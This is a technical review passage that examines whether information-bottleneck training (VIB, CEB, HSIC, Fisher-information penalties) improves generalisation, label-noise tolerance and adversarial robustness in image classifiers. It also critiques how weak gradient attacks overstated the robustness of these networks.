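A collapsed ten-class network is wrong on 90% of both the training and the test data, so it has no generalisation gap. Even in less extreme cases, a network with lower test error can have a larger gap. For example, a network with 5% training error and 6% test error has a gap of 1 point, while one with 0% training error and 5% test error has a gap of 5 points.

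The information theorems bound the gap between training and test error, so a lower test error supports them only if the training error is also known. In Alemi and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the penalty did affect this gap. At small β, test error exceeded training error, the usual sign of overfitting, and letting more information through raised the label information on the training set but not always on the test set. For the ImageNet gains, we can't tell from test error alone whether the networks overfitted less or learned better features.

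Fischer tested memorisation by giving the Fashion-MNIST images fixed random labels. Deterministic networks began to memorise the labels after about 40 epochs. VIB and CEB networks with ρ below 6 had not learned them after 100 epochs, so their generalisation gap stayed near zero. Fischer considers this a minimum test of robust generalisation.

Each training image keeps its random label throughout, so an encoder that outputs only this label has 3.3 bits of input information and no superfluous information on the training set. It would score as well under the exact objective as an encoder that recognises clothing, so the objective alone does not explain why the networks failed to memorise the labels. They probably failed because the penalty acts from the start, while memorising reduces the classification loss only after many epochs.

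### Penalty, noise or clustering

Setting β = 0 in VIB removes the penalty but keeps the random encoder. This is an imperfect control for the penalty, because the network then learns to shrink its own noise. Alemi and colleagues saw σ approach zero, leaving a nearly deterministic network. This is consistent with its accuracy of 78.87% on the ImageNet features, against 78.75% for the deterministic baseline. *Cell Variational Information Bottleneck Network* (2024) describes the same tendency in networks with noisy feature maps and adds the penalty to prevent it.

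Fixing the amount of noise isn't enough by itself. If the noise has variance 1 and nothing limits the activations, the network can make them a hundred times larger, so that the noise hardly affects them. Kirsch and colleagues penalised the spread of the activations, for example through the logarithm of their variance within each class. Without noise, the network can lower this penalty without changing any prediction by halving all activations and doubling the next layer's weights. Noise of a fixed size prevents this, because smaller activations are harder to distinguish from the noise.

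Kirsch and colleagues tested bottleneck penalties by training networks with and without added Gaussian noise whose differential entropy is zero (a standard deviation of about 0.24). The noise was necessary for the penalties to work, whether or not the network used dropout. With the noise, stronger penalties reduced overfitting. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that rounding errors may supply some noise when none is added, but that these networks would need a much stronger penalty for a similar effect.

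In these methods, the noise and the penalty together limit the size of differences between activations relative to the noise. Switching off one at a time cannot show how much each contributes, so comparisons with other regularisers are more useful. Dropout multiplies activations by random zeros and ones, so a network cannot reduce its relative effect by making them larger. Achille and Soatto, in *Information Dropout* (2016), derived multiplicative noise from the bottleneck objective and showed that dropout is a special case. On MNIST, tuned dropout removed only 4 of the baseline's 138 errors, while VIB removed 25. But the published confidence penalty removed 21 without any noise or limit on the representation, so most of the gain did not depend on either.

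The third candidate is the pull towards class means. Amjad and Geiger observed that once a network has noise in its representation, the compression term favours compact clusters. Fischer and Alemi's CEB includes the pull explicitly. They remove the noise at test time, so the accuracy gains depend on where training has put the activations. Comparing CEB with a network that has the same noise and the same overall spread of activations, but no pull towards class means, would show whether clustering improves accuracy beyond what noise does.

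### Reference distributions learned from the data

Changing the reference distribution while keeping the rest of VIB tests how much the shape of the penalty matters. In their paper on minimum description length, Sefidgaran and colleagues gave each class five Gaussian references, whose means and variances follow a moving average of the codes during training. They chose this design because their description-length bound permits a reference that depends on the data and the labels. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder and a linear decoder, it reduced the generalisation gap and improved accuracy over VIB by about 2.5 points, averaged over five runs.

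They also tried a "lossy" version, which computes the penalty on noisy copies of the codes but passes the original codes to the decoder, so the noise affects training only through the penalty.

*Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) gives a more systematic way to choose the reference. For a given set of images, the average penalty is lowest when the reference equals the average of the encoder's output distributions. If each output is a Gaussian, this average is a mixture with one Gaussian per image. The method approximates it with a mixture of far fewer components, learned while the network trains. Each component moves towards the codes in proportion to how well it already matches them, a calculation similar to attention in language models. The penalty meanwhile pulls the codes towards the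 components.

The method outperformed both VIB and the earlier method that used references for each class on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a four-layer convolutional network and a ResNet. The lossy variant generally did better than the lossless one.

These gains have two possible explanations. A better-fitting reference makes the bound tighter, so training comes closer to the true bottleneck objective. It also lets each class form several clusters wherever convenient, instead of drawing all codes towards the origin. Sefidgaran and colleagues favour an explanation based on the structure of the codes and reject I(X;Z) as a predictor of the gap. The accuracies alone are not enough to choose between these explanations, but a fixed reference is clearly a handicap and may account for some of VIB's mediocre results.

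### Concept bottleneck models

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies the penalty to the layer of human-readable concepts, to keep that layer from carrying unrelated details of the image. Galliamov and colleagues added two versions of the penalty to several existing designs and trained every model from scratch. One version estimates the information that the concepts carry about the image, and the other uses entropies.

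| Dataset | Comparisons | Higher class accuracy with the penalty | Unchanged | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| aPY (everyday objects and animals) | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

On CUB, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 4.7 points. On aPY, the accuracy of one of the simpler designs rose from 79.7% to 86.0%. On AwA2, half the results fell, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals. Galliamov and colleagues attribute the modest changes on AwA2 to the dataset's simplicity. They also chose the penalty's settings on CUB, which may help explain why accuracy rose in every case there.

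The evidence that compression caused the gains is weak. Some unpenalised models compressed their inputs more than the penalised ones. Trying six values of the penalty weight β gave inconclusive results, so the paper used 0.5 throughout. If compression improved accuracy, changing β should have had a visible effect.

### Training on wrong labels

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, found that VIB was less accurate than a plain network when trained on mislabelled data, although Fischer's random-label experiment might suggest that a bottleneck protects against such data. With about 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, a plain 34-layer ResNet reached 77.78% and VIB with β = 0.01 reached 73.80%. With 50% symmetric noise, which replaces half of the labels with random ones, the plain network reached 79.4% and VIB stayed at chance level, 10%.

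Huang and colleagues argue that the label term forces the representation to fit the wrong labels. This explains a gradual decline in accuracy, but not why VIB learned nothing. They saw such a decline when the test accuracy of a bottleneck method for networks of linked documents fell from 69.5% to 55.1% between epochs 20 and 100.

The collapse point offers a better explanation. If half of the labels are redrawn uniformly from ten classes, 55% remain correct, and the true class of an image gives only about 0.9 bits about its training label, compared with 3.3 bits when the labels are clean. Recognising the class then reduces the loss by less than a third as much, while the penalty on information is unchanged. A β that is harmless with clean labels can therefore be high enough to keep the network from learning. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their method worked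 better as they lowered β.

LaT-IB trains one encoder for clean labels and another for wrong ones, and sorts the examples between them. On CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, 9% of them wrong, it reached 94.17% test accuracy, against 86.11% for VIB. With 40% of labels wrong, it reached 87.95%, against 73.80%. Running a separate label-cleaning method before training VIB gave 91.24% in the noisier case, better than LaT-IB. LaT-IB also mixes images and replaces doubtful labels with the network's own predictions, so its advantage over VIB cannot be attributed to the information terms alone.

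### Data from a different source

Fischer also tested the two CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original test set. Accuracy fell from 97.51% to 93.6% for the strongly compressed network (ρ = 0) and from 97.06% to 91.9% for the weakly compressed one (ρ = 5). The strongly compressed network was therefore 1.7 points more accurate on the new images, but this result comes from one pair of networks and about 2,000 images.

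A related task is detecting inputs unlike the training data. VIB and CEB allow this by measuring, in nats, how far an image's code departs from the reference distribution. Fischer tested how well this measure separated normal images from random noise, handwritten digits and upside-down clothes in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. A score of 100 means perfect separation and 50 is chance.

| Unfamiliar input | Deterministic network, using the entropy of its predictions | VIB, ρ = 4 | VIB, ρ = 0 | CEB, ρ = 0 |
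|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.5 | 100 | 57.1 | 100 |
| Handwritten digits | 88.4 | 100 | 66.7 | 94.4 |
| Upside-down clothes | 88.6 | 100 | 52.7 | 90.7 |

The weakly compressed VIB network performed perfectly, and the strongly compressed one performed worst of the four. Fischer's explanation is that the VIB network at ρ = 0 had lost label information, and that losing too much information does more harm here than keeping too much.

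One way to prepare a model for changing conditions is to train it on data from several environments and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Ahuja and colleagues proved in 2021 that this requirement alone can be insufficient in linear classification, and that adding a form of bottleneck constraint repairs important failures when the stable features contain all the information about the label. The proof covers only linear models and the two requirements together, so it gives no reason to expect that VIB or CEB, trained on data from a single source, will do better when that source changes.

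## Whether low information can limit the damage of a small perturbation

A bottleneck penalty can lower errors on ordinary inputs without protecting a network against an attacker, who chooses the inputs. The argument that compression does protect it has three steps:

1. A perturbation can change the prediction only by changing the representation Z.
2. If Z keeps little information about the input, it has little room to carry the perturbation.
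3. If Z hardly changes, the output barely moves.

*Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this argument as the intuition behind bottleneck defences. The first step holds whenever all later layers compute from Z alone, and the third holds if those layers are not too steep. The second step is weak because low information limits how many codes a network can tell apart, but not how far an input must move to get a different code. A 1-bit code, for example, can change only from one value to the other, but that change reverses the prediction.

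### Two features with the same information

Suppose the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one feature equal to 10Y and another equal to 0.01Y. The input also has 20 irrelevant coordinates, each set to +10 or −10 by a separate coin flip. An attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.02.

| Encoder | Input information | Superfluous information | Inputs misclassified under attack |
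|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 1 bit | 0 bits | none |
| Sign of the second feature | 1 bit | 0 bits | all |
| Signs of the first feature and all irrelevant coordinates | 21 bits | 20 bits | none |

The attack flips the sign of the second feature, from 0.01 to −0.01, but moves the first only from 10 to 9.98. The encoder that keeps all the irrelevant coordinates is robust, while one of the two perfectly compressed encoders fails on every input.

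The two 1-bit encoders output the same code on every input that normally occurs, so any statistic computed from normal inputs, labels and codes is the same for both. They differ only on inputs that never occur without an attack. Mutual information is an average over normal inputs, so it doesn't reflect this difference. It also doesn't depend on the distance between inputs, which limits what an attacker may do.

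Multiplying the second feature by 1,000 would make it as hard to flip as the first but leave every information value unchanged. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) calls the standard bottleneck "blind" to such rescaling of the input.

Discarding irrelevant coordinates can still help. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of a feature equal to Y and 0.1 times each of 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, which are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On normal inputs the noise changes the score by about 0.03, too little to affect the prediction. But an attacker who shifts all 1,000 coordinates by 0.02 in the same direction moves the score by 2, enough to reverse the prediction. A network that ignored these coordinates would resist the attack. A bottleneck penalty does little to make the network ignore them, because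 if the encoder adds noise of variance 1 to the score, they contribute only 0.0007 bits of superfluous information.

### VIB on two toy problems

Fischer's hypothesis concerned fragile features that predict the label less well than robust ones. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, built a small problem of this kind. The first feature always has the same sign as the label, and its size is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The second has a size between 0 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The best encoder therefore sends the first feature's sign, which is one bit, and ignores the second feature.

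A VIB classifier with a two-number code did not ignore the second feature. An attack that added 1 to this feature or subtracted 1 from it, depending on the label, could fool the classifier. Korshunova and colleagues simulated the attack by sampling inputs whose second feature has the wrong sign for the label. They did not use a standard search within a size limit because moving the first feature could change the true label. One normal input in ten also has the wrong sign, so the classifier's mistakes here are partly ordinary errors.

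They suggest that gradient descent, the approximate objective or the conflict between the objective's two terms may be responsible. The encoder's noise may also contribute. If the mean of the code rises in proportion to the first feature, inputs whose first feature is 0.1 or −0.1 have almost the same noisy code. The second feature then supplies label information that the code would otherwise lack.

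In a second problem, which Korshunova and colleagues took from Tsipras and colleagues, one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 others is 0.3 times the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so a shift of 0.6 reverses what they indicate. VIB appeared not to use these fragile features, but only when it sampled its codes at random and not when it used the mean code. Under the exact objective, the sign of the fragile features' average is a better code than the robust feature. Each contains 1 bit of information about the input, but the sign is correct 99.9% of the time and provides 0.99 bits of information about the label, against 0.71 bits for the robust feature.

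### Invariance to nuisances

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a theorem that seems to support the compression argument. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the lighting in a photograph. If Z keeps all the label information in the input, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

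The right-hand side is the superfluous information, so a representation with none is unaffected by any nuisance. Achille and Soatto cite the experiments of Alemi and colleagues as evidence of resistance to "adversarial nuisances".

The attacker uses the label to choose an adversarial perturbation, so the perturbation is not a nuisance in this sense. In the two-feature example, the attack subtracts 0.02 from the second feature for one class and adds 0.02 for the other. The theorem also covers only variation already present in the data. If the data included random shifts of ±0.02 that were independent of the label, the second feature would take the values 0.03 and −0.01 in one class and 0.01 and −0.03 in the other. An encoder that grouped these values by class would have no superfluous information and be invariant to the random shifts, but an attacker could still change the predicted class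 by moving 0.03 to 0.01.

### HSIC and the HBaR penalty

Wang and colleagues replaced mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence through kernels. If (X′, Z′) is an independent second draw of an input and its representation, and k and l are the kernels for inputs and representations, then

HSIC(X,Z) = E[k(X,X′) l(Z,Z′)] + E[k(X,X′)] E[l(Z,Z′)] − 2 E[E_X′ k(X,X′) · E_Z′ l(Z,Z′)].

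The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between inputs X and their codes Z is large when similar inputs have similar codes and dissimilar inputs have dissimilar ones. For Gaussian kernels, it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. Unlike mutual information, it is easy to estimate from a batch of samples.

HSIC also depends on distance. Suppose two equally likely inputs are very far apart, and the kernel for the codes is Gaussian with width 1. HSIC is 0.247 if the codes are 3 apart and 0.098 if they are 1 apart, but the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

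Their method, HBaR, adds two terms to the ordinary classification loss and sums them over all layers Z₁, …, Z_M:

loss + λₓ Σⱼ HSIC(X,Zⱼ) − λ_y Σⱼ HSIC(Y,Zⱼ).

The first term penalises dependence on the input, and the second rewards dependence on the label. Wang and colleagues support the first term with two theorems for networks with a single output number h(X), as in binary classification.

The first theorem has the form

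HSIC(X,Z) ≥ c Var(h(X)),

where c depends on upper limits on the functions involved. A low HSIC would therefore mean that the output varies little across inputs. This includes the variation that separates the classes, since a classifier that outputs 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest has a variance of 1. The theorem therefore limits how far an accurate network can reduce its HSIC, and it does not involve perturbations.

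The constant c must also depend on the later layers, because the assumptions limit how large those layers' outputs can be but not how steeply they can rise. In the example with two inputs, moving the codes from 1 apart to 0.01 apart divides HSIC by almost 8,000, but if the next layer multiplies its input by 100, the output and its variance stay the same. Shrinking the activations would therefore lower the first HSIC term, as it lowers Kirsch and colleagues' penalty when no noise is added, but it would also reduce the reward for dependence on the label.

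### The bound on output changes

The second theorem concerns perturbations directly. It assumes that the input has d independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation σ. For every shift δ that changes no coordinate by more than r,

E|h(X+δ) − h(X)| ≤ (C r d/σ) √(−2 log w(r)) HSIC(X,Z) + o(r).

C is another constant, w(r) is any function that goes to zero with r, and o(r) is a remainder that shrinks faster than r. The proof uses the fact that HSIC limits the covariance between the output and each input coordinate. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's identity makes this covariance equal to σ² times the average derivative of the output with respect to that coordinate, so small average derivatives should mean small changes in the output.

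The proof has a gap here, because Stein's identity gives the average derivative but the proof uses the average of its absolute value. Consider a network with one input of standard deviation 1 and the output cos(100x). Its average derivative is zero because the rises and falls cancel, but a shift of about 0.03 can take the output from 1 to −1. Without the faulty step, the argument limits only the average signed change, in which increases for some inputs offset decreases for others.

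The bound also gives no number for a perturbation of a given size, such as 8/255, because the size of the remainder isn't stated. As r goes to zero, the factor √(−2 log w(r)) grows without limit. For any smooth network whose output depends on its input, the right-hand side must therefore exceed the true change once r is small enough, however sensitive the network is. Wang and colleagues infer that the output is almost constant under small perturbations if HSIC is small enough to offset this factor. But a trained network's HSIC doesn't shrink with r, so it can meet this condition in the limit only if it is zero, which would mean the network ignores its input.

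The theorem also applies one fixed shift to all inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues define robustness by the worst shift for each input. In the two-feature example, adding 0.02 to the second feature of every input flips only the class whose second feature was −0.01. An attacker who chooses the sign separately for each input flips both classes. A limit on the average absolute derivatives would cover this stronger attack when r is small, but the proof does not establish such a limit.

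The result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Gaussian inputs can fall anywhere, including between the classes, so a network's behaviour there affects HSIC. In the two-feature example, no inputs fall between the classes, and the robust and fragile encoders have the same HSIC because they produce the same codes. HSIC also does not reliably rank trained networks by robustness. In one of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinary network had a lower HSIC between the input and its last hidden layer than the HBaR network did, but was less robust.

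Even a correct theorem about HSIC would imply little about mutual information. If the kernels never exceed 1, Pinsker's inequality gives HSIC(X,Z) ≤ 2 I(X;Z), with the information in nats, so very low input information does force HSIC to be low. But a perfect classifier for two balanced classes needs at least 0.69 nats, so the upper bound on its HSIC is at least 1.39. This adds no restriction, because HSIC with these kernels cannot exceed 1.

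### Fisher information

Pensia and colleagues bring distance into the objective by adding a penalty on Fisher information,

Φ(Z|X) = E‖∇ₓ log p(Z|X)‖²,

which measures how quickly the distribution of the code changes as the input moves. It also equals twice the rate at which I(X;Z) starts to fall when Gaussian noise is added to the input. For an encoder that multiplies the input by a matrix A and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1, Φ is the sum of the squared entries of A.

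The Fisher information, Φ, separates the two features. An encoder that outputs 0.1 times the first feature plus noise and one that outputs 100 times the second plus noise both have average codes of 1 and −1. Each holds about half a bit of information about the input, but Φ is 0.01 for the first encoder and 10,000 for the second. Pensia and colleagues prove that low Fisher information implies low input information. The converse is false, because the second encoder has low input information but high Fisher information.

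They also derive a guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote over random codes. Its margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely votes. For any η > 0, the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same under every shift of length up to ε is at least

P(margin > √η) − (ε²Φ + o(ε²))/η.

With the encoder based on the first feature, every input has a margin of about 0.68. For η = 0.25 and ε = 1, the bound guarantees that at least 1 − 0.01/0.25, or 96%, of predictions are safe, and in fact all of them are. With the second encoder, the bound is far below zero at ε = 0.02, where the attack succeeds on every input. Unlike the HBaR theorem, this result covers attacks that use a different shift for each input.

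The guarantee also has a remainder, which matters for steep encoders. Suppose the code is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3,000x)), where x is the second feature. At x = 0.01 and x = −0.01 the code is almost certain, so its distribution hardly changes under tiny shifts and Φ is only about 0.0000008. A shift of 0.02 still reverses the code for every input. Pensia and colleagues assume a uniform limit on the remainder, but for an encoder this steep the limit would be too large to be useful.

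### Worst-case mutual information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, object that Fisher information describes average sensitivity near the normal inputs. They let an attacker move every input by up to ε and look for the shifted inputs X′ that have the lowest mutual information with their representation. They define the representation's vulnerability as the drop from the mutual information for the normal inputs to this minimum.

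In the two-feature example, an attacker can push the second feature above zero for both classes. The sign encoder then outputs the same code for every input, so its information falls from 1 bit to zero. The encoder based on the first feature loses no information.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, when K classes are equally frequent, every classifier built on the representation has an error under attack of at least

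1 − (worst-case information + log 2)/log K.

With ten classes and a worst-case information of 1 nat, the error is at least 26%. With two classes the bound is never above zero, so it is uninformative. Under the theorem, high worst-case information is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The theorem also points in the opposite direction to the compression argument, since a representation with too little information cannot support a robust classifier. Zhu and colleagues therefore train representations to maximise worst-case information.

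### Excessive invariance

A network can also be vulnerable because it does not respond to changes that alter an input's true class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input whose true class has been changed, by a perturbation that need not be small, while the network's activations or predictions stay the same.

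To construct such examples, Jacobsen and colleagues trained invertible networks that output class scores and other numbers that the classifier ignores. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet, and a gradient-based search produced similar failures in an ordinary 152-layer ResNet. In a simpler task, a network separated points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10 with 100% accuracy, but the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's predictions.

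Compression does not help prevent this weakness. In the two-feature example, an encoder that uses only the second feature gives the same code when the first changes from 10 to −10. An encoder that uses the signs of both features could detect the conflict, but the bottleneck objective does not favour it. The signs always agree on normal data, so both encoders have 1 bit of input information.

To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to prevent it from succeeding. This moves all the label information into the class scores. They prove that the scores keep this information when the inputs change, provided that the change adds no label information to the ignored numbers and creates no new synergy between those numbers and the scores.

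Training against small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist perturbations within a size limit were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks were. Some changes within the limit alter the true class, and a network trained to ignore them keeps its original prediction. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't rule out this weakness.

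### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Some recent bounds on adversarial error do include distance, but not the information in a representation. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, proved for binary classification with ReLU networks that

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + δ L ‖C‖.

Here δ is the maximum size of the attack, L is an upper limit on how much the encoder can stretch a distance, and ‖C‖ is the size of the final layer's weights. Barsbey and colleagues call a network "compressible" if its weights are concentrated in a few neurons or directions, so that the rest can be removed. For weights of the same overall size, more concentration raises L. In their experiments, more concentration also lowered robust accuracy, even with adversarial training.

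Concentrating an encoder's sensitivity in one direction can lower input information while making the worst case worse. Suppose an encoder multiplies 100 independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1 by a matrix and adds noise of variance 1. If the matrix keeps one direction at full strength and drops the others, the code has 0.5 bits of input information. If it shrinks all 100 directions to a tenth, the code has 0.72 bits. Fisher information is 1 in both cases because it adds up the squared sensitivities in all directions. But the worst shift of a given size moves the average code ten times as far in the first case, because an attacker can put the whole shift in the most sensitive direction.

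*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses the training set to compute upper and lower bounds on the error under attack. Both bounds depend on a count called the adversarial complexity, and as the training set grows they converge on this count divided by the number of examples. The bounds help to assess a trained model but do not link robustness to compression.

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, does use mutual information, for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The theorem states that

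I(A*;A) + I(A;Ã) − I(A;δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X;X̃),

where A* is the correct action, A the model's action, X̃ the attacked input, Ã the resulting action and δ the perturbation. Tai calls the first term capability and the next two together robustness. The proof bounds capability by H(A*) and robustness by I(X;X̃) separately, so it does not show that raising one lowers the other. For one model under perturbations of 4/255, the right-hand side is about 5,000 nats, while the measured capability is about 7.5.

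The theorem also does not bound the number of errors. If an attack made a robot reverse every movement, its normal and attacked actions would still determine each other, so I(A;Ã) would be as high as possible even though the robot failed at its tasks.

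## Bottleneck-trained networks under attack and under image corruption

No theorem shows that low input information limits the damage from a small perturbation, so the claim that compression protects networks rests on experiments. Researchers train a network with VIB or CEB, attack it, and measure its accuracy on the attacked images. This accuracy overstates robustness if the attack misses perturbations that would fool the network. The favourable results for VIB and CEB came from attacks that can fail in this way against these networks, and stronger attacks later removed all the measured robustness on MNIST and most of it on CIFAR-10.

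### Gradient attacks and AutoAttack

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes a pixel outside the allowed range, the attack moves it back to the edge. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and rises at every step reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and an attacker can restart it from other points and keep any run that succeeds. If one run has a 5% chance of fooling the network on a given image, 100 independent runs have a 99.4% chance of fooling it at least once.

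An L∞ attack limits the change to each pixel value. An L2 attack limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so it can change a few values a lot. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8 gives an L2 size of 443. Changing one value by 100 gives an L2 size of 100 but exceeds an L∞ limit of 8. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack sets no limit and searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

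Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can overestimate robustness because of its fixed step size and because it uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. If the correct class's score exceeds all others by 110, the other classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD cannot move. Dividing all scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it reduces the lead to 1.1 and restores the gradient. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where rescaling the scores alone made PGD much more effective.

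Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and continue from the best point found so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses a loss based on the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

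### Gradient obfuscation and its warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Some defences contained steps with no useful derivative. Others used random noise, so a gradient computed from one sample was misleading. A third group made the gradient vanish or explode over a very long computation. Adversarial training did not have this problem.

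An attacker can deal with noisy gradients by averaging the gradient over many samples at every step. This matters for VIB because it normally samples its codes at random when it classifies. Fischer and Alemi's CEB networks drop the noise at test time, so any gradient obfuscation in them must come from the shape of the loss.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
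- An attack that sees only the network's outputs succeeds more often than one that uses its gradients.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the size limit does not raise the success rate.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not make the attack more successful. They say an evaluation should never rely on the fast gradient sign method alone, and they recommend adapting the attack to the defence, because existing attacks were tuned on other networks.

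A defence can pass the five-sign test and still depend on obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) shows this for parametric noise injection, which improved accuracy under standard attacks, and recommends adding attacks that average over the noise. Gradient-free attacks are not a safe substitute, since Carlini and colleagues found that when these attacks fail, the network is most often randomised.

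### VIB against one-step and L2 attacks

Alemi and colleagues attacked their MNIST networks with the fast gradient sign method and with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They averaged each prediction over 12 sampled codes, which gave the attacker a more consistent gradient. Under the fast gradient sign method, the deterministic network kept about 5% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 1% at 0.5. A network with dropout kept about 16% and 5%, respectively. VIB did better than both, and its advantage grew with β.

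The deterministic and dropout networks fell to 0% accuracy under the L2 attack, while VIB networks kept much higher accuracy over a broad range of β. VIB networks also required larger changes, concentrated in fewer pixels, when Alemi and colleagues tried to get ten images of zeros classified as ones.

The networks still resisted the L2 attack as β approached zero, where the information penalty has almost no effect, so the penalty cannot be the whole cause. Alemi and colleagues point instead to the form of the classifier. Their Gaussian encoder with a softmax decoder behaves approximately like a quadratic classifier, and earlier theory had found that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones.

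The ImageNet attack targeted the network with β = 0.01, whose codes carry about 45 bits, and used 30 images that the network classified correctly. The goal was to make it label every image "soccer ball".

| Network | Attacks that reached the target | Average L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| New layers, deterministic | all | 6.45 |
| Original network | all | 14.43 |
| New layers, VIB with β = 0.01 | 17 of 30 | 43.27 |

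Alemi and colleagues write that the 13 attacks that missed their target still often caused a misclassification, and according to the caption to their example images, all of them changed the classification. Fooling the original network, which had no bottleneck, also required image changes more than twice as large as fooling the deterministic baseline did, so the baseline was easy to beat.

A more serious problem is that an L2 attack with no size limit should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of a football. The 13 failures therefore mean that the search stopped too early, which is the third warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. The same applies to the MNIST accuracies above 0%. For attacks of this kind, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate. The sizes in the table favour VIB, but a search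 that follows poor gradients also returns changes larger than necessary.

### CEB against PGD

Fischer and Alemi used iterative attacks. On CIFAR-10 they compared CEB with plain networks and with a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples from an L∞ attack. They removed batch normalisation from the networks in their main comparison.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under L2 attack |
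|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no batch normalisation | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| Plain, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| CEB, no batch normalisation | 93.9–95.1% | often above the adversarially trained network | over 80% |
| CEB, with batch normalisation | – | rarely above 10% | – |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | about 46% | 45.7% |

Robustness rose as the penalty became stronger (lower ρ). Many CEB networks withstood the attack used in adversarial training better than the adversarially trained network did, without losing accuracy on unperturbed images. This would be a remarkable result if the attack were strong enough, because adversarial training was the only defence in Athalye and colleagues' study that the new attacks had not weakened.

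Two results in the table raise doubts. Batch normalisation greatly changed robustness under the L∞ attack, so the result depended on the architecture as well as the penalty. Fischer and Alemi report that lower ρ still gave higher robustness with batch normalisation, but starting from a very low level. Under the L2 attack, the adversarially trained network did worse than the plain ones, which they take to mean that adversarial training fails to protect against other attacks. The L2 attack may also have been too weak to test the plain networks, in which case the 80% for CEB would be inflated too.

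The L∞ attack also left little room to correct wrong steps. Its 20 steps added up to only 4/3 of the limit, so each was 0.53 for a limit of 8. A pixel that moved the wrong way for ten steps needed the other ten to return to its starting value. Steps this small are enough on a smooth loss surface, where the first gradient points roughly the right way, but not on an irregular one.

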